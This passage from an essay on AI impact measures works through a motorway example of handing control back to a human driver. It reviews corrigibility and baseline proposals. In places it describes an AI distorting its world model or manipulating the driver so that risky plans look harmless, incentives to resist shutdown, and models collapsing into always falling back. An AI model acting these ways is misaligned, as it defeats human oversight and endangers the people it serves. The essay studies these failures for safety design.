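so the manoeuvre is no longer free. But if everyone who crashes in the manoeuvre would also have crashed after a stop, the harm rate is zero. Crash statistics alone can't settle which is right, because no driver experiences both outcomes. Under the frozen-human model, the harm rate is zero in any case, since every driver would have crashed anyway.

The one-sided penalty in the table misses this harm because it averages before it compares. Lindner and colleagues favour comparing probabilities over comparing single simulated trajectories, because in a chaotic environment two trajectories will differ a lot whatever the agent does. Their concern applies here too. With one simulated stop as the baseline, the absolute penalty for continuing under the measured model would be 0.999 about once in fifteen tries and 0.001 the rest of the time. Averaging removes that randomness,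 but it also lets drivers whom the manoeuvre saves from a bad takeover offset drivers whom it kills.

### Why a better forecast is not enough

With a pessimistic model of the driver, the AI gets a penalty for normal driving if every difference counts, and no penalty for dangerous driving if only harm counts. The optimistic model, in which she takes over instantly, gives sensible penalties for both normal and dangerous driving but leaves out how the AI stopping abruptly affects her. The model based on measured responses is more realistic than either, but it still gives bad results because people cope badly when the AI stops abruptly. Better data would make the forecast more accurate, but the AI's driving would still be compared with a dangerous event.

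Naiff and Goel argue that it is safer for an impact measure to overestimate an action's impact than to underestimate it, because an AI that holds back more than necessary only loses some usefulness. This argument holds for a robot next to a vase. On the motorway, however, an AI that overestimates the impact of driving may stop driving, which is the dangerous choice.

The stop-now baseline also gets worse as people come to depend on the system. Suppose the driver starts using her phone on the motorway because the system has never failed. In the simulator example, a handheld device raised the share of drivers who missed a 5-second budget from 6.6 to 18 per cent. The absolute penalty for continuing rises from 0.065 to 0.179, although the AI drives no differently. Under the one-sided measure, any manoeuvre with a crash probability up to 0.18 incurs no penalty, so the AI can take more risks as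 its user becomes less able to do without it. The never-deployed baseline stays at 0.002, while the added crash probability from an abrupt stop rises from 0.064 to 0.178.

A penalty could in principle penalize the AI for the dependence itself, by comparing "drive today, then stop" with "stop now". If the crash probability after a stop rises from 0.066 to 0.18 over 228 working days, each day's trip adds 0.0005. With λ = 20, the AI gets a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.01 per trip, so it keeps driving. Computing this penalty would also require a rollout that ends with a stop, and a model that predicts how one more day of use changes the driver.

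People may adapt. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper, considers the objection that users will learn how far to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines. It responds that a search engine returns results for users to evaluate, whereas an agent carries out a plan that users have to track as it unfolds, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. This makes adaptation harder but doesn't rule it out, and a driver who has had one bad scare may watch the road more closely. Either way, a forecast based on the first month of use may be wrong a year later.

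### People in recent impact papers

Papers on impact from 2025 and 2026 do not seem to address how people who rely on an AI respond when it stops. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, gives its agent a theory of mind, a model of what others think and want, but still measures side effects from the stop-now baseline, partly because not acting then incurs no penalty. It also penalises only negative effects. With the measured model of the driver, these two choices together mean that the risky manoeuvre incurs no penalty.

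*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets people correct it or switch it off. The AI has five goals: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. They are weighted so that the safety goals take priority over the task. The no-op, or "do nothing" action, used to measure impact is assumed to leave the world exactly as it is. This removes the need to forecast how anyone would respond, but in the motorway example it would mean that the car, the lorry and the driver all freeze in place, which is impossible at 110 km/h.

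The deference goal is more useful here. In Nayebi's model, the AI can act without asking, wait for a person's decision or switch itself off. Waiting scores +1, and both of the other choices score −1. The AI is therefore penalized if it switches itself off, but not if it waits and the person switches it off. This avoids the problem with the never-deployed baseline, which gives an AI a reason to resist shutdown. But it assumes there is time to wait, and robotaxis in San Francisco blocked streets while they waited for a person's decision.

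Nayebi also proves that the AI benefits people on average, but the proof needs two assumptions. The first is that a person always switches the AI off when, from what she can observe, she expects its action to be worse than a shutdown, but people in the gauge experiments often failed to act on faults that were plainly on the screen. The second is that an immediate shutdown does no harm on average, but a driver with a 6.6 per cent chance of crashing after a shutdown is clearly worse off than if she had been driving herself.

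### Replacing the abrupt stop

If the problem is the abrupt stop in the baseline, a designer can replace that stop with something safer. The table gives the penalties for three proposals, one of them in two versions. The fallback's crash probability is invented, and the figure for an abrupt stop again assumes the measured model.

| Baseline | Crash probability in the baseline | Continuing (absolute) | Abrupt stop (absolute) | Risky manoeuvre (one-sided) |
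|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-safe fallback | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.063 | 0.047 |
| Delegating to the driver since she left home | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.064 | 0.048 |
| Delegating to the driver from 9:20 | 0.066 | 0.065 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradual handover from 9:20 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.062 | 0.046 |

All the proposals except delegation from 9:20 give sensible, nearly identical penalties. The choice between them therefore depends on what a designer has to know to use each one, and on whether the system could do what its baseline describes.

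### A known-safe fallback

Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy they know to be safe and use it as the baseline. One example is the fallback manoeuvre that UN rules prescribe for motorways. With that baseline, the forecast of the driver's response matters much less. Lindner and colleagues warn that designing such a policy can take a long time and isn't always feasible.

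Designers can build a reliable fallback for small control problems. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) reports experiments that combine a learned policy with such a fallback. In one task, the AI has to swing a pendulum upright. The fallback alone always reached the goal, with an average score of −373. The best learned policy scored −341 but reached the goal only 77 per cent of the time. A conservative combination, which used the fallback for 88 per cent of its actions, always reached the goal and scored −215. So a fallback can make a system both safer and better at its task, at least for a pendulum, whose physics the designers know completely. Nobody has a comparable model of a city street, where a stopped car may block an ambulance.

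This kind of baseline also puts no penalty on falling back, so a system may learn to fall back every time. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) shows this in a maze where a model can either try to reach the goal or go to an easy safe square. When the reward for the safe square was 0.4, standard training produced a model that went there every time within a few training steps. Every tested value from 0.3 upwards had the same result with one of the methods, while a value of 0.1 drove the use of the safe square towards zero. The paper proposes a training method that avoids this collapse. An impact penalty doesn't reward the fallback directly, but if λ is large enough, falling back scores better than any other action. If a thousand robotaxis all fell back for this reason, they would bring a city to a standstill.

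### Always delegating to the human

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2021 that an AI should not make things worse than if the user handled them alone. She calls this the Hippocratic principle. The baseline is an AI that delegates every decision to the user. In simplified notation, the condition is that at any time T at which one might measure the outcome,

E[ max( V_user(T) − V_AI(T), 0 ) ] ≤ ε

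V_user(T) is how good the user would expect the outcome to be if she acted alone, V_AI(T) is how good she would expect it to be with the AI acting, and ε is a small tolerance. The comparison is made separately for each way the world might be, and the expectation E averages the results.

That order changes the penalty for the risky manoeuvre. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the driver is equally likely to be alert, with a crash probability of 0.002 after a stop, or distracted, with a probability of 0.13. The average is 0.066, as in the measured model, and measured against that average the manoeuvre incurs no penalty. Under Kosoy's condition, the penalty is 0.048 if she is alert and zero if she is distracted, or 0.024 on average. Even if the AI doesn't know whether its driver is alert, the high risk of stopping with a distracted driver can't offset the risk that the manoeuvre adds for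 an alert one.

But Kosoy's set-up leaves out the takeover. The user and the AI share one set of controls, and the AI decides who has them, so control can pass between them instantly. On the motorway, the baseline depends heavily on when the delegation begins. If the AI has delegated since the driver left home, the baseline is as good as the never-deployed one, but if it starts delegating at 9:20, the baseline amounts to an abrupt stop.

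Kosoy's related theoretical work relies on the human's judgment. According to *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, her algorithm occasionally delegates an action to an external advisor so that it can learn even in environments with traps, meaning mistakes it can never undo. In another version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the advisor need not be perfect but must prefer good actions to bad ones reliably enough. Kosoy calls this assumption "unrealistically strong", and it would be even less realistic for a pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected in a storm.

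Nearly any AI also meets the condition on tasks that users have almost no chance of completing alone. Nobody in a robotaxi can take the controls, so "the user" would have to mean the remote workers and their queue.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes Kosoy's proposal as closely related to its own baseline, in which nobody deploys the agent and people carry on improving the world. The paper uses this baseline to judge how badly an AI has performed, not as a penalty. In a small simulated world, the baseline is worth about 7.8 points. About 4.1 of these come from what people had already achieved when the AI became available, and 3.7 from what they would go on to achieve without it. Nearly half of the baseline is a forecast of human activity, which is modelled as a simple rule that moves things towards what people want. The forecast starts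 when the AI first becomes available, before anyone depends on it. That makes the baseline reasonable for judging a new system, but it becomes harder to estimate the longer people have lived with one.

### Handing over gradually

A third replacement is a world in which the AI withdraws gradually. In the car, it would announce that it is about to stop driving, then keep driving for another 10 seconds. The crash probability of 0.004 in the table comes from adding the 0.2 per cent risk of driving by hand to the share of drivers who, in the lognormal example, would still not have taken over after those 10 seconds (about 0.17 per cent). This estimate is probably too low.

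For office software, gradual withdrawal might mean weeks of notice, so that people can finish what they've started and find another tool. Evidence from chatbot outages suggests that notice would help, because much of the difficulty was that people didn't know whether to wait. But no study has compared bans or outages with notice to those without it.

A designer could also spread the handover over the whole period of use. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey, recommends "graduated autonomy design" for older adults, who may come to rely on assistants for tasks such as navigation and scheduling. Under this design, the system periodically gives manual tasks back to its user. One letter about the Polish endoscopists called for something similar, which was practice with the AI switched off.

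Practice has a cost if the AI is better at the job. Suppose that the driver takes the wheel herself for one encounter in twenty. Her average crash probability while the system works rises from 0.001 to 0.00105. If the practice keeps the crash probability after an abrupt stop at 0.066 instead of 0.18, it saves 0.114 each time the system stops. It is worthwhile if the system stops more often than once in

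0.114 / 0.00005 = 2,280

encounters. For a very reliable system, practice would cost more lives than it saved, unless it also had other benefits. Users may resist it as well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* mentions early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

A gradual handover also requires a system that still works. Air France 447's autopilot lost its speed readings, so it could not have kept flying normally for another ten seconds. A gradual baseline describes a company or an AI that decides to withdraw well, but it poorly predicts what happens when a system breaks down.

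### The case for a simple baseline

Drivers do not take over instantly, but assuming that they do gives the same penalties in the calculation as the never-deployed baseline for everything except stopping, and it needs no data on takeover times. This is a good reason to hesitate before replacing the assumption with a detailed model of the human response.

A detailed model can easily be wrong. The studies of Italy's ban reached different conclusions about whether inexperienced programmers got more or less done without ChatGPT, and one assumption about the spread of takeover times raised the limit on λ from 10 to 36. More detail can also be harmful in itself. Lindner and colleagues, following Armstrong and Levinstein, advise against giving an agent too detailed a picture of the world, because it may base its decisions on irrelevant information. In their example, an agent that forecasts online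 sales should use broad totals rather than model each customer separately. The average crash rate of people who drive by hand is similarly broad, unlike a simulation of where one driver will look in the next two seconds.

An AI might also distort its model of the world. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent has an incentive to do this because it uses that model to compute its own impact, and a distorted model can make its plans look harmless. Which distortion helps depends on the deviation measure. If every difference counts, an AI rewarded for driving benefits from modeling the driver as alert, because the penalty for continuing is then 0.001 instead of 0.065. If only harm counts, it benefits from modeling her as asleep. It could instead change the driver's behavior, for instance by giving her fewer reasons to look up.

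*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* warns of a related problem with using a predicted person as a standard. Developers train language models with a penalty for straying from a base policy, which predicts text. The paper proves that if the base policy is a learned prediction of how a trustworthy person would act, the penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent. Today's systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, but the paper's experiment with a language model suggests that the result matters in practice. The theorem concerns imitating a trusted person, not predicting how a driver responds to a stop, so it supports the worry about exploitation only by analogy.

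Companies could exploit a flexible baseline too. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing an AI agent's actions like insurance risks, by comparing each with a default action. The contract fixes the default in advance, so the operator can't later pick whichever default gives the smallest charge. But if the baseline relied on a detailed human model, an operator could argue over whether the crash probability after a stop is 0.029, 0.066 or 0.103, with some evidence for each figure.

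The weakness of the simple baseline is that it still doesn't penalize abrupt stops. A designer could fix this by adding a separate penalty for stops that nobody requested, similar in aim to Nayebi's deference goal. In the example, a penalty of 0.064 would make the instant-takeover baseline match the never-deployed one. This added penalty should not apply when a person switches the AI off, because that would give the AI a reason to resist.

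The penalty for stopping would still depend on a forecast of how the driver responds, but an error in that forecast would affect only the decision to stop. If the true crash probability after a silent stop is 0.22, a penalty of 0.064 is less than a third of what it should be, but the penalty for changing lanes would stay the same.
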